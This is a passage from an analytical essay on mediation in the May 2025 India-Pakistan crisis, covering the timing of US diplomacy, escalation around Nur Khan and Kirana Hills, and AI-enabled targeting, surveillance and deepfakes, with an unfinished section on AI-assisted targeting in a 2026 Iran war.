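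The earlier time is almost certainly right. It puts Vance's call about five hours before the first explosion at Nur Khan, so the explosion cannot have prompted the call. Clary made this argument in May 2025 from the CNN report alone, and Modi's speech to parliament in July supports it. According to PMIndia, his official website, Modi said Vance had tried to reach him several times on the night of 9 May while Modi was meeting defence officials. Modi had good reason to play down the American role, so his account is stronger evidence than that of American officials. The explosion may well have deepened the alarm, as the New York Times sources said.

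Nobody has published the intelligence. Clary suggests that Washington may have seen Pakistan preparing short-range ballistic missiles, but doubts that conventional missiles alone would have changed US policy so abruptly. He also raises the possibility that the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear weapons had changed. Modi says Vance warned him that Pakistan might launch a major offensive, which fits the missile explanation better, though Vance may not have told him everything.

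The call did not restrain India. According to Shah and colleagues, Vance described a way out that he thought Pakistan would accept, but Modi was non-committal and said that India would answer any Pakistani escalation with greater force. A US warning of an imminent attack gives a government reason to hold back, but also reason to prepare its own strike. Modi was with his commanders when Vance was trying to reach him, so India may already have been planning the air-base strikes, and it is impossible to say whether the warning affected them.

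### The strike on Nur Khan

Each side says the other escalated first that night. India says Pakistan attacked 26 places in the early hours of 10 May, and Chauhan puts the start at about 1 am. Pakistan says it fired only after India had hit its air bases. The apparent interception over Sirsa, about 130 kilometres inside India, soon after midnight supports India's version, but the evidence that the missile was Pakistani comes from Indian press reports.

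Around the time Vance phoned Modi, Pakistan's military spokesman was telling reporters that the Indians "should take a hit". At about 2:15 am he claimed that India had fired six missiles that landed in India's own state of Punjab. Clary found no evidence for this and wonders whether Pakistan wanted a pretext for firing its missiles or had misread signs of the coming Indian attack. Both sides were probably preparing to strike when Vance called, and Clary doubts that either could have been sure whose turn it was to attack.

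India struck at least 11 sites with decoy drones, radar-hunting drones and cruise missiles. It cratered runways and hit hangars, and satellite images confirm damage at most of the air bases India named. Pakistan says it hit 15 Indian air bases. India admitted limited damage at four places, and Clary found no images of serious damage at any.

Nur Khan mattered most because of its location. The base is a 20-minute drive from the capital and a little over a kilometre from the Strategic Plans Division, which handles Pakistan's nuclear planning. An Indian air marshal reminded reporters that the base is effectively in Islamabad, which suggests India intended the strike as a message. Clary thinks Pakistan may have seen the attack as more dangerous than India meant it to be. He also points out that hitting an air base near nuclear planners is very different from trying to hit the planners themselves.

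At about 8 am Pakistan announced that its prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, the plainest nuclear signal of the crisis. Half an hour later Washington announced the phone call between Rubio and Munir, which Clary thinks the signal may have prompted. Michael Kugelman, a South Asia specialist, told Reuters that Pakistan's announcement may have been an indirect request for mediation. Three hours after the announcement, Pakistan's defence minister said that no meeting had been scheduled. The foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said there had been no cause for nuclear alarm.

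### Thirty seconds to judge a missile

In early July 2025 Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Sharif, gave a more frightening account. He told the Pakistani channel Geo News that when India fired a BrahMos cruise missile at Nur Khan, Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether it was a nuclear attack. Northeast Herald's *Pakistan had 30-45 seconds to respond* (2025) quotes him adding that Trump's role deserved appreciation. People have since repeated the figure to show how little decision time is left in South Asia, but it is unverified. Sanaullah is a politician who had a reason to play up the danger, and no Pakistani officer has published data to support him. Even *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia*, an essay that worries about shrinking decision times, describes the figure as reported and unverified.

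The number is physically plausible. BrahMos flies at nearly three times the speed of sound, or roughly a kilometre a second, so it covers 30 to 45 kilometres in that time. A ground radar can detect a low-flying missile only within about that distance, because the curve of the earth hides it farther out. The warning could have been this short if Pakistan was relying on a radar close to the base. Radars nearer the border, or in aircraft, would have given more warning.

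But Pakistan did not have to decide anything before the missile landed. A government faces such a deadline only if it keeps nuclear weapons ready to fire and fears losing them to the first blow. By Yusuf and Zeb's account Pakistan does not keep them ready, and one missile could not have destroyed its arsenal. Its leaders could wait a minute to see whether the explosion was nuclear. They also had a strong reason to expect a conventional one, since debris suggests that India had already fired BrahMos missiles with conventional warheads on 7 May. A separate Stimson Center article says that the missile currently has a conventional role, but adds that an enemy's beliefs about a weapon matter as much as its capabilities. Some Pakistani officials believe that BrahMos can carry a nuclear warhead.

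Whatever the true figure, mediators can act only before a missile is launched or after it hits.

### Sargodha, after Pakistan had called

In August 2026 Chauhan, who had retired that May, described the last morning in a lecture to a Delhi think tank. By his account, Pakistan "picked up the phone" at about 10 am to say it wanted to talk. The head of the air force asked him whether to proceed with a planned strike on the air base at Sargodha. Chauhan told him to go ahead and asked for two more targets. The air force proposed Skardu, in the far north, but switched to Bholari because of bad weather. Brut's *Operation Sindoor* (2026) quotes these remarks at length, along with Chauhan's explanation for an Indian munition that may have fallen on the Kirana Hills near Sargodha, which many people link with Pakistan's nuclear programme.

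Chauhan had said something similar three weeks earlier. According to Hindustan Times' *'Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting'* (2026), he said India had kept Pakistan waiting and had more waves of strikes planned. According to Business Today's *'We had not even executed half of our plans'* (2026), he said India had carried out less than half of its plans. In June 2025, he had said simply that India accepted Pakistan's request when it came.

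Chauhan's account needs some care because he wants to show that India was in control throughout, and The Caravan criticises him for leaving out the lost jets and dismissing the mediators. The 10 am call he describes is also hard to reconcile with the official Indian timeline, in which the Pakistani officer tried to call at 9:15 am but first got through at 1:15 pm. An Indian journalist close to the government has reported a short conversation at 10:38 am about a feared attack on Karachi's port, possibly with a more junior Indian officer. No Pakistani source gives the hour of India's strike on Sargodha. Still, satellite images show damage at Sargodha and Bholari, and the Indian air force had said in May 2025 that both were hit in a later wave than Nur Khan. Chauhan also gained nothing diplomatically by admitting that India bombed a country that had just asked to talk.

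If Chauhan is right, a request to talk did not pause the strikes. India's forces had what he calls a "free hand" from the politicians, and he seems to have approved the strike on Sargodha without consulting them. A mediator who had persuaded India's foreign minister at that moment would not yet have reached the man choosing the targets. More than six hours passed between when Pakistan first tried the hotline and the agreement. Chauhan used some of that time to ask for more targets, which AI targeting software can supply quickly.

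The other obstacle was India's rule, set in advance, that "the last strike or the winning note" would always be its own. If both armies follow that rule, neither can stop. In May 2025 the rule did no lasting harm, apparently because each side could believe that it had already won. According to Chauhan, Pakistan sought a ceasefire partly because it thought its own strikes had worked, and two days later it was still looking for satellite pictures to prove this.

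On the evening of 10 May, after the halt agreed by the two sides' commanders had begun, people in Srinagar and other towns still heard explosions and air-defence fire, and India accused Pakistan of repeated violations. Pakistani defence sources told a reporter in Lahore that both sides had launched autonomous drones that nobody could recall and that would fly until they crashed or were shot down. Nobody has confirmed this, and it is a convenient excuse for breaking a ceasefire. Neither government called off the agreement, and the firing died down.

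### The sum

Vance's call is the natural point to start timing from, because it was the first time in the crisis that the US president or vice president pressed either prime minister to stop the fighting.

| Step | What happened | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the danger | Intelligence reaches Washington on the morning of 9 May | Not known |
| Deciding to step in | Three officials agree on a plan and Vance briefs Trump | A few at most |
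| Reaching the people who command | From Vance's call with Modi to the announcement of Rubio's call with Munir | 11 |
| Getting matching promises | From then until the two Directors General agree | 7 |
| Passing orders down | From the agreement to the halt | 1½ |
| Total from Vance's call | | 19½ |

The 18 hours from Vance's call to the agreement made up about a fifth of the fighting. American officials had hoped to stop it within 12 to 18 hours, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima (2025), so they just about managed it. (The steps before the call would add a few hours, including the hour that Vance spent trying to get through.)

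The 11 hours in the third row are an upper limit, because Rubio and Munir must have finished talking some minutes before Washington announced the call. American officials were also on the telephone all night, but they had been dealing mainly with Dar, a civilian. The Wire describes the Rubio–Munir call as the first time in the crisis that Rubio had called Munir, who commanded the forces, directly. It came more than three days after the first strikes.

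India was responsible for much of the delay over the next seven hours. Its officer did not take the Pakistani call at 9:15 am, officially because he was in meetings, and the two men did not speak for another four hours. Pakistan asked again through its mission in Delhi shortly after noon. Clary thinks New Delhi was probably still deciding what its officer should say. Chauhan's remark about keeping Pakistan waiting suggests some of the delay was deliberate. Faster communications would have saved very little of this time.

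The other half of the comparison is the mediation window. Vance's call came too late to prevent that night's strikes, since the apparent Pakistani missile over Sirsa came only about two and a half hours later. The next night of strikes might have begun about a day after the call. The heaviest strikes on 7 and 10 May and the Pakistani drone attacks had all come in darkness, and daylight gave diplomats a break in which to work.

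That break was already shrinking. India attacked radars on the morning of 8 May, and if Chauhan's times are right, it was still bombing air bases in mid-morning on 10 May. Pakistan had also planned a 48-hour operation but abandoned it after about eight hours, according to Chauhan in PTI's *Pakistan planned 48 hour operation against India*. If both sides had carried out their plans, there would have been no quiet day for negotiations. The mediators had enough time partly because Pakistan chose to stop early.

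### Who stopped it

Trump announced the ceasefire as the result of "a long night of talks mediated by the United States". In posts collected by the White House (2025), Rubio said that he and Vance had spoken over 48 hours to both prime ministers, both national security advisers, the Indian foreign minister and Munir. Indian officials said that the two countries had worked out the agreement directly, and called it a "stoppage of firing and military action" rather than a ceasefire.

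The American and Indian accounts conflict less than they seem to. The American officials who spoke to Treene said they had not helped to draft the agreement and saw their job as getting the two sides to talk. India claims that its own officer settled the terms with a Pakistani officer. The calls on the morning of 10 May suggest that both accounts are true.

Rubio told Dar that the Indians were ready to stop, and Dar replied that Pakistan would stop if they did. Rubio then told Jaishankar, the Indian foreign minister, that Pakistan would stop firing if India did. Dar described the first conversation to Shah and colleagues, and an Indian official who knew about the call described the second. So one source in each government confirms that Rubio carried conditional promises. Clary thinks Rubio may have presented the idea of stopping to Pakistan as India's, which was defensible because India had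 said since 7 May that it would only respond to Pakistani attacks. Neither side then had to feel that it was the one asking.

The order of events also supports Washington's account. Rubio had spoken to Munir before 8:30 am, and the Pakistani officer first tried the hotline at 9:15 am. At 1:50 pm, before the two armies had agreed anything, Dar said on television that Pakistan was observing a "virtual pause" because of assurances from Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan. Ashley Tellis of the Carnegie Endowment told the BBC that the outcome would not have happened without Rubio. Bisaria, who thought Pompeo had exaggerated his part in 2019, said this time that the Americans may have played the main diplomatic role, perhaps by amplifying India's positions in Islamabad.

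India also has a strong case that its military pressure led Pakistan to stop. Its strikes on the air bases exposed Pakistan's vulnerability and probably did as much as any telephone call to make Munir willing to stop. Ghai, the Indian officer on the other end of the hotline, said a year later that Pakistan had been compelled to negotiate and "requested to stop", according to IANS's *‘Pakistan requested to stop’* (2026). But if India had the upper hand, someone still had to persuade it not to press its advantage. Clary concludes that India considered further strikes and decided that the drawbacks and danger outweighed the benefits. It is not known how much Rubio's call influenced that decision.

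The larger American claims are the weakest. Trump later said he had used trade to get the ceasefire, which India denies. Rubio announced that the two governments had agreed to talk about a broad set of issues at a neutral site, and India denied that within hours. He had offered Pakistan help with "constructive talks", which Clary reads as an inducement because India insists on settling its disputes with Pakistan bilaterally. Clary suggests that India may have agreed to something narrower, such as talks on terrorism, and that American diplomats described it in terms Pakistan would like. The quarrel over credit annoyed Modi, and Crisis Group (2025) thinks it weakened Washington's standing in New Delhi.

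Other governments helped too. The Saudi minister Adel al-Jubeir visited Delhi and Islamabad during the fighting, Iran's foreign minister went to both capitals, and Britain pressed for restraint. Sharif thanked six countries besides the United States, and Dar spoke of three dozen. There is little evidence of what most of them achieved. After Rubio's call, India reportedly ignored calls from Pakistan's foreign minister and traditional allies, so the Americans had better access than the others for at least a few hours.

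### Would an earlier call have worked?

Tanvi Madan of the Brookings Institution told the BBC that Rubio's call to Munir might have been the crucial moment. She wondered whether making the same call on 7 May, when Pakistan was already claiming to have shot down Indian jets, might have prevented everything that followed.

On 7 May both governments had a success to show their public, whereas Washington had been unable to offer Pakistan one on the day of the Balakot strike in 2019. India had said its strikes were over, and its army had contacted Pakistan's. Rubio had been calling officials in the region since the day of the strikes, but he had only a general idea of how to reach a ceasefire. Vance also signalled to both sides in an interview that the White House was not much concerned about the fighting.

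But Pakistan had turned down India's own approach that day, and its leaders had apparently decided that shooting down jets was not enough. On the evening of 9 May its military spokesman was still promising that India would get a reply. Munir would have needed a strong reason to stop before hitting back, and it is hard to see what Washington could have offered him that India would also have accepted. An earlier call would probably not have prevented Pakistan from retaliating, but it might have kept the retaliation smaller, or made Munir readier to stop after the drone attacks, before either side had hit an air base.

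Vance's call on the evening of 9 May came too late for that, and it went to Modi, although the intelligence apparently concerned Pakistani plans. There is no public record of Rubio speaking to Munir that evening. Washington was also short of people in the region. Tamanna Salikuddin, a former National Security Council official, pointed out to the Wall Street Journal that the Trump administration had not yet appointed an ambassador to either country.

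## AI targeting and surveillance in the Indian and Pakistani forces

In the May 2025 fighting, the Indian Army used AI to track Pakistani guns and radars, and Pakistan's air force linked its sensors so that one aircraft could use another's radar data. Such tools leave mediators less time only if they speed up the stages of a crisis when mediators can act.

### Which steps get shorter

| Step after the militant attack | How long it took in 2025 | What AI could shorten |
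|---|---|---|
| Attribution | India blamed Pakistan within days but published little evidence | Searches of phone records, intercepts and video |
| Political decision | 7 days, to Modi's meeting with his chiefs on 29 April | Almost nothing |
| Choosing targets and preparing | 8 days | Much of the sorting and matching |
| Strike | 22 minutes on 7 May | Very little |
| Damage assessment | Pakistan was still looking for pictures two days after the ceasefire, by Chauhan's account | Most of it, given good images |
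| Reply | About a day to Pakistan's first drones, three days to its missiles | The preparation, but not the choice to reply |

Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* follows target selection through an imaginary war. Software continually scans satellite pictures for changes, such as unmarked trucks visiting a disused site, and flags sites for closer review. Bad sensor data or a wrong label at this stage can carry through to the strike.

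This kind of search helps most against mobile targets. India did not need AI to find the militant headquarters at Muridke and Bahawalpur or the air bases it hit on 10 May, since they had stood in the same places for years. Guns, radars and missile launchers that move are harder to find, and a force that can track them has a reason to hit them before they move again.

Attributing an attack is harder to automate. Software can find a phone number in intercepts, but India and Pakistan argue about whether the Pakistani state backed the gunmen, and a government has to decide how much proof of that is enough. The slow investigation after the Mumbai attacks gave Manmohan Singh room to wait, which a faster one might not have done.

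An essay on military AI in South Asian Voices goes much further, claiming that AI-enabled systems bypass attribution and deliberation "almost entirely". That is roughly true of air defence. India's Akashteer network links the army's air-defence units and feeds into the air force's control system. According to Carnegie Endowment's *Military Lessons from Operation Sindoor* (2025), Pakistan at one point sent more than 600 drones at once across India's western front, too many for a minister to approve each interception. Shooting down a drone over Indian territory also gives Pakistan little reason to retaliate. But AI did not bypass political deliberation before the strikes of 7 May. The essay is more persuasive on tracking data, which air-defence networks also pass to strike aircraft and ground units.

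### The Indian Army's own account

Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the Indian army's information systems during the fighting, described them to reporters in October 2025. According to Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025), the army used about 23 applications to build a common picture of operations, intelligence and supplies. AI merged reports from many sensors. Small language models, compact versions of the systems behind chatbots, helped sort and analyse the material. AI also helped staff review the previous three hours of fighting, and commanders used heat maps to decide where to send resources.

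Another application collected electronic intelligence. The army had trained its model on about 26 years of data to recognise a Pakistani sensor by its frequency and signature, track its movements and identify the unit that owned it. Sahni also credited a weather app that covered areas deep inside Pakistan with helping gunners aim at long range.

Sahni said that these tools had shortened the army's "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to hitting it, and that humans had stayed in the loop. He also gave a figure of 94 per cent accuracy, which other writers have stretched. In ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India’s first AI-enabled operation*, the figure describes how well the system predicted where a gun or missile unit would be along the border. A commentary in Asia Times treats it as the accuracy of a targeting system and warns that, over hundreds of strikes, the remaining few per cent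 could include a disastrous mistake. The warning is reasonable, but the arithmetic is shaky because Sahni did not explain how close a prediction had to be to count as correct, or whether anyone checked the spot before firing.

He was also describing his own department's work, most of which served the army. The air force fired the missiles at Pakistan's air bases, so his briefing explains little about the strikes that came closest to widening the war. The three-hour reviews and post-strike assessments matter most to a mediator, because a staff that quickly learns what its last strikes achieved can propose the next ones sooner.

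### Pakistan's network and China's help

Pakistani officials have talked more about networks than about AI. Four told Reuters, in an investigation that RNZ (2025) republished, that Pakistan had linked sensors in the air, on land and in space. Two said a Pakistani system called Data Link 17 connected Chinese equipment with other hardware, including a Swedish-made surveillance plane. The plane stayed well back and sent its radar picture to J-10 fighters nearer the border. The fighters could then switch off their own radars, which can reveal an aircraft's presence, so Indian pilots would have had less warning.

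None of this requires AI, though Pakistan's air force has run a Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Computing since 2020. The centre works on electronic warfare, recognising threats and merging data. Indian officials told Reuters that India was trying to build a similar network.

How much China helped Pakistan with surveillance is less clear. In May 2026 Chinese state television interviewed engineers who had worked in Pakistan during the fighting. *China confirms it helped Pakistan's air force during war with India* (Choi and Zhang) calls this the first Chinese confirmation of on-site technical support. One engineer said his team had tried to ensure the Chinese equipment performed at its "full combat potential", according to The Wire's *On China's on-site support to Pakistan in Op Sindoor*.

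The Caravan treats real-time Chinese intelligence support as a fact, and Indian officers have said that China backed Pakistan both openly and covertly. The South Asian Voices essay, however, found no sign that the Pakistani air force's AI centre shared operational systems or live data links with China. The engineers' interviews do not settle whether China supplied live surveillance, which is very different from keeping fighters working.

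If China did supply live targeting information, India would have little reason to trust it as a mediator, a role China offered to play in 2019. *The War of Disruption* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, recommends treating Chinese assets in Pakistan, including the port complex at Gwadar, as legitimate targets if Chinese personnel again operate alongside Pakistan's military. If India attacked those assets, a mediator would have to stop a war involving three nuclear powers.

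### What each side has changed since

Anil Raman, a retired Indian brigadier at Takshashila, describes Pakistan's military reforms in ThePrint's *How Pakistan’s new military structure could challenge India’s escalation strategy* (2026). In August 2025 Pakistan created an Army Rocket Force Command for conventional long-range strikes. In November a constitutional amendment replaced the post of chairman of the joint chiefs, which had never carried command of the three services, with a Chief of Defence Forces. Munir took the new post in December and remained army chief. On 20 August 2026, after the opposition walked out, parliament passed a law that gives the post operational command of all the armed forces, according to The Express Tribune's *NA passes Defence Forces Act 2026* (2026).

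Raman sees an advantage in keeping the rocket force separate from the nuclear forces, because Pakistan can then fire conventional missiles without seeming to threaten nuclear use. The separation is limited, however. According to Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025), Munir also has full command of the division that manages the nuclear stockpile. Pakistan has also traditionally described several of its missiles as able to carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, as South Asian Voices (2025) notes. An Indian commander who sees a launcher moving may therefore not know which force it belongs to.

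The new structure gives mediators one person to call. In May 2025, Rubio first called Munir more than three days after India's first strikes. But Raman notes that Pakistan's separate headquarters used to have to coordinate a reply, which took time and held back escalation. Pakistan has now removed much of that delay.

India has reorganised mostly at lower levels. DRDO's *Newspaper Clippings* (2025), a press digest from India's defence research agency, describes new "Rudra" brigades, which combine several kinds of troops; artillery regiments with surveillance and loitering-munition batteries; and plans to give drone platoons to about 400 infantry battalions. The larger reforms are still proposals. A later DRDO digest (2026) reports that Chauhan asked the defence minister in April 2026 to approve theatre commands, which would put all three services in a region under one officer. Raman wrote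 in August that the plan still awaited final approval.

| | In use in May 2025 | Set up since | Announced, planned or on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | The army's 23 applications; the Akashteer air-defence network | Rudra brigades; new drone and artillery units; the first integrated battle groups | A military language model, which Sahni promised for about April 2026; 52 surveillance satellites; theatre commands; a rocket force |
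| Pakistan | Data Link 17; the air force's AI centre | Army Rocket Force Command; Chief of Defence Forces and a joint headquarters | Chinese J-35 stealth fighters, KJ-500 early-warning aircraft and HQ-19 air defences |

The right-hand column needs some scepticism. India's army chief said in January 2026 that the country was raising a rocket force, but Hoover Institution (2026) noted that the military had talked about one since 2021 without unveiling it. Pakistan's purchases began as Chinese offers, and by May 2026 the two countries had signed only an initial arrangement for the J-35, according to Asia Society's *PLA Watch #21* (2026). Most of what either side has actually set up since the fighting either gives troops more drones or changes who gives the orders, though better software may come later.

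### Raman's case for speed

Raman (2026), in *The Velocity Gap Between Pakistan and India*, argues that the side that acts faster gains more from a short war than the side with the stronger forces. He defines velocity as how quickly a government can assign blame, authorise force, carry out a limited operation and establish its version of events before diplomats step in. Once the major powers decide that further fighting is too risky, the stronger side runs out of time to use its strength.

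He thinks India was slow in May 2025. Its intelligence services quickly concluded that Pakistan was responsible, but officials had to turn that conclusion into evidence they could use in public. Separate departments handled legal review, diplomacy and military planning. India fought well once Modi gave permission, but by then foreign pressure was building. In April and May, Pakistan's lobbyists in Washington arranged more than 60 contacts with policymakers and other influential people, while India's arranged four.

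Raman wants India to do this preparatory work in parallel and to put its long-range conventional weapons under one joint command in a crisis. The July paper from his institute adds that politicians should approve some strikes in peacetime, so that commanders can launch them once a defined trigger occurs. It says external mediation "inherently penalises the slower actor". The Cold Start doctrine rests on the same reasoning but uses tanks instead of missiles.

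The timing of events in May 2025 does not fit the argument well. India chose when to start, and almost three days passed before Vance called Modi and pressed him to stop. India hit its most important targets after that call. Pakistan's lobbying did not make Washington hurry either, since Vance was still calling the conflict "none of our business" on 8 May.

Raman warns against reading too much into the lobbying figures, which leave out ordinary diplomacy. Later pieces from his institute are less careful. *The War of Disruption* puts all 60 contacts before the first strike, although the filings Raman cited cover April and May together. Takshashila Institution's *An Honest Anniversary* (2026) does much the same.

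His explanation for the 15-day wait is also doubtful. India's army chief, General Upendra Dwivedi, recalled in Herald Goa's *‘If You Ask a Pakistani…’* that on 23 April, the day after the attack, the service chiefs agreed that something had to be done. If India then spent two weeks preparing evidence for the public, it is odd that it published so little.

Raman is more convincing about the end of the war. Chauhan said that India had carried out less than half of its plans, so the ceasefire did come before India had used all its advantages. Whether that was a loss depends on what India wanted. *Calibrated Force*, from the British defence institute RUSI, judges that India largely achieved its stated objectives despite losing aircraft. Raman also counts Munir's reception at the White House among Pakistan's gains from the early ceasefire. But Pakistan had thanked Trump for the ceasefire while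 India denied that he had arranged it, which seems a likelier reason for the invitation than fast decision-making.

Dwivedi responds to the charge of slowness by saying that the 22-minute strike of 7 May disrupted Pakistan's decision cycle, according to New Kerala's *How India's 22-Minute Strike Broke Pakistan's War Cycle in Op Sindoor*. This doesn't answer Raman, who agrees that India carried out its strikes well but objects to the two weeks before them. Pakistan also doesn't appear to have been paralysed, since it shot down Indian aircraft that night and, by India's account, was attacking with drones a day later.

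The proposals could make mediation harder even if Raman's history is wrong. The July paper proposes that India destroy Pakistani launchers before they fire, using real-time intelligence and permission granted in advance. AI surveillance would make this far more practical because the launchers move. A Pakistani commander who expected such a strike would have a reason to fire early. If a mediator persuaded India's prime minister to hold fire, the order would still have to reach everyone who already had permission to shoot.

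According to the paper, India would give advance permission only for predefined triggers and would not attack Pakistan's nuclear forces. But avoiding those forces requires software, or a tired officer, to tell a nuclear launcher from a conventional one, and Pakistan's missiles make that difficult.

### The munition at Kirana Hills

Before it bombed Sargodha air base on 10 May 2025, India sent loitering munitions to look for the radars around it. In August 2026 Chauhan said one of them failed to find its target, ran out of fuel and came down at Kirana Hills, about ten kilometres north of the base. Deccan Chronicle's *Op Sindoor Drone Hit Pak's Kirana Hills by Accident* describes the hills as the home of Pakistani nuclear assets. Chauhan said India had not been aiming at the hills.

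The Indian air force told reporters two days after the fighting that it had not hit Kirana Hills. In July 2025 The Times of India reported that satellite imagery suggested it had. Pakistan's foreign ministry rejected Chauhan's account and said that no strategic asset or sensitive infrastructure had been compromised, according to The Week's *Did Indian loitering munition hit Kirana Hills* (2026). The ministry's statement does not rule out that something fell there and did no harm.

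An accident like this can happen when a radar-seeking munition circles an area and finds no target. If the crew below switch their radar off, the munition may detect no signal and keep searching until its fuel runs low. It can then fall somewhere nobody chose, although someone chose the area it would search. Searching for radars this way doesn't require modern AI, and better software might help prevent such accidents, for instance by steering a munition that is running out of fuel away from places on a forbidden list.

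The Caravan says that Chauhan's account shows the danger of inadvertent nuclear escalation. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) defines that term more narrowly. It calls escalation inadvertent when a state acts on purpose without knowing that it is crossing the other side's red line, and accidental when a malfunction or human error leads a state to do something it did not intend. By these definitions Chauhan described an accident, but India deliberately sent radar-hunting weapons to within ten kilometres of a site linked to nuclear forces. Pakistan might have seen the loss of those radars as the start of an attack on the site, even if every munition had worked perfectly.

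If Pakistan had read the crash as a strike on its arsenal, Rubio, who was on the phone that morning, would have needed an explanation from India within an hour or two. Two days later, India said publicly that it had hit nothing there, and it did not explain the crash until 15 months later. If Chauhan is right, a mediator who relayed India's first answer would have passed on a falsehood, which Pakistan could have checked by inspecting the wreckage. India may not have known where the munition had landed, but the mediator would still have lost credibility at a bad moment.

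### AI-made fakes

Mediators also had to check for fake images, video and audio. Modern Diplomacy's *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia* describes how, in the hours after the strike on Nur Khan, people shared AI-made satellite images, deepfake videos of explosions and damaged airfields, and a fake recording of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert. During the crisis, a deepfake of Pakistan's prime minister appearing to concede defeat also went viral before anyone exposed it. Indian television channels showed old or AI-generated footage as if it came from the battlefield.

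The article offers no evidence that any leader acted on a fake. The military channels and Washington's own intelligence would have been much better sources than social media, and a mediator who could call Munir could ask him about a nuclear alert. But the recording was more plausible because Pakistan was giving contradictory accounts that morning of whether its National Command Authority would meet, which also made it harder for an American official to work out which signals were genuine.

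The deepfake of the prime minister threatened mediation because a ceasefire needs both leaders to look as if they stopped by choice. If much of the public believes its leader has just surrendered, he has a reason to order one more strike to prove otherwise. False pictures of damage may make stopping easier by letting a government claim a success it did not have, so a mediator with accurate satellite images might hesitate to publish them.

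Ordinary checks could have stopped the hoax call of 2008, but they do not help against a fake that reaches the public first, because privately telling the prime minister the truth does not correct what the public believes. According to the article, India and Pakistan have no shared way to report or check suspected AI-made material, so each has to convince the other through channels that are already overloaded.

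### Whether better information buys time

Horowitz and colleagues argued in 2019 that automation, used well, could process warnings quickly, carry leaders' decisions faster and, in nuclear operations, "buy more time for decision-makers in a crisis". They also warned that poorly used automation could push forces to fight at machine speed, and that people under stress might accept a system's advice without questioning it. They were writing before armies had language models and had mainly older, rule-based software in mind.

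Early warning has given governments in South Asia more time, though they did not use all of it for diplomacy. In 2019, Pakistan expected a missile strike and used the hours beforehand to alert Western ambassadors and prepare its own missiles. In May 2025, American intelligence let Vance call Modi about five hours before the Nur Khan strike, but India struck anyway.

The kind of information matters too. Dwivedi says Pakistan chose to de-escalate after satellites gave it a full view of India's military posture. In The Hitavada's *Pak planned 48-hour op against India*, Chauhan says Pakistan stopped because it must have expected to lose more by going on and did not yet know what its own strikes had hit. These are Indian guesses about Pakistani thinking, but they are consistent with each other. AI would show a leader sooner that the enemy is about to strike, which is a reason to stop, and that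 his own missiles missed, which is a reason to fire again.

Pakistan's rocket force commander, Lieutenant General Nauman Zakaria, told a security conference in Singapore in May 2026 that decision-makers now have "seconds not minutes", according to *India's dangerous military mindset*, an opinion column in The Express Tribune. That may be true for the crew of an air-defence battery. Raman gives a more useful breakdown of the chain from sensor to weapon, in which political delays take hours, delays between the services take minutes and technical delays take seconds. Software that removed every technical delay would leave the political delays almost unchanged. Giving commanders permission in advance would remove the political delays without AI.

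Carnegie India concludes from the crises since 1999 that leaders on both sides have contained escalation more skilfully than people usually recognise, though it doesn't think they have become less willing to take risks. If so, many of the pauses in these crises came from caution, and faster staff work would not remove that caution.

The wait before the 2025 strikes is a partial exception. Modi told his chiefs to act "at your own time", so the date seems to have depended on when the forces were ready. If AI had cut their eight days of preparation to three, India would probably have struck about five days earlier, and its leaders would not have used those days to reconsider. So far, though, the time between an attack and India's response has not shrunk. India waited 11 days after the attack at Uri in 2016, 12 after Pulwama in 2019, and 15 after Pahalgam in 2025. The army describes the 2025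 operation as its first cross-border operation with heavy use of AI.

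## The 2026 Iran war: AI-assisted targeting at scale, and the mediators who worked during it

The United States and Israel have used AI targeting on a far larger scale than India or Pakistan. They attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, during American talks with Tehran about its nuclear programme, and bombed it for almost six weeks before Pakistan brokered a first ceasefire. If AI targeting can take away the time that mediators need, the effect is likely to be visible in this war.

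### How fast the bombing went

Trump gave the order less than ten hours before the first strikes, which began at 1:15 am Washington time. The table shows the running totals that the US military announced for its own forces. The first comes from Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026), the second from Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), the third from Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM Reports Strikes on Over 5,000 Iranian Targets in First Ten Days* (2026), and the last two from editions of CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). (CENTCOM is US Central Command, which ran the American campaign.)

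| Period | Announced total at the end | Average per day in the period |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | Over 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days 2–4 | Over 2,000 | About 330 |
| Days 5–10 | Over 5,000 | About 500 |
| Days 11–13 | About 6,000 | About 330 |
| Days 14–38 | Over 13,000 | About 280 |

Rough averages, based on rounded totals, suggest that American forces hit around 3,500 targets in the first week. Israel said it hit 500 on the first day. Airwars puts the two countries' combined total at about 4,000 in the first 100 hours, more than the US-led coalition against Islamic State hit in its first six months.

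### The software, and what people approved

The main American tool was the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one map. Image-recognition models draw a box around anything that looks like a target, and an analyst checks the label. The system then ranks the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Staff used to copy this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

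Maven also included Claude, Anthropic's language model, which let staff question the data in ordinary language. A Washington Post report, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, said that Maven and Claude had suggested hundreds of targets, given their coordinates and ranked them. The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* adds that Claude did not identify objects in images. The Pentagon was already cutting ties with Anthropic, which had refused to drop its contract limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

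Israel used different software. The Economist reports that American planners were astonished when the Israelis arrived with a bank of thousands of Iranian targets, each already matched to a weapon. The targets included missile launchers, factories and the homes of Iranian leaders.

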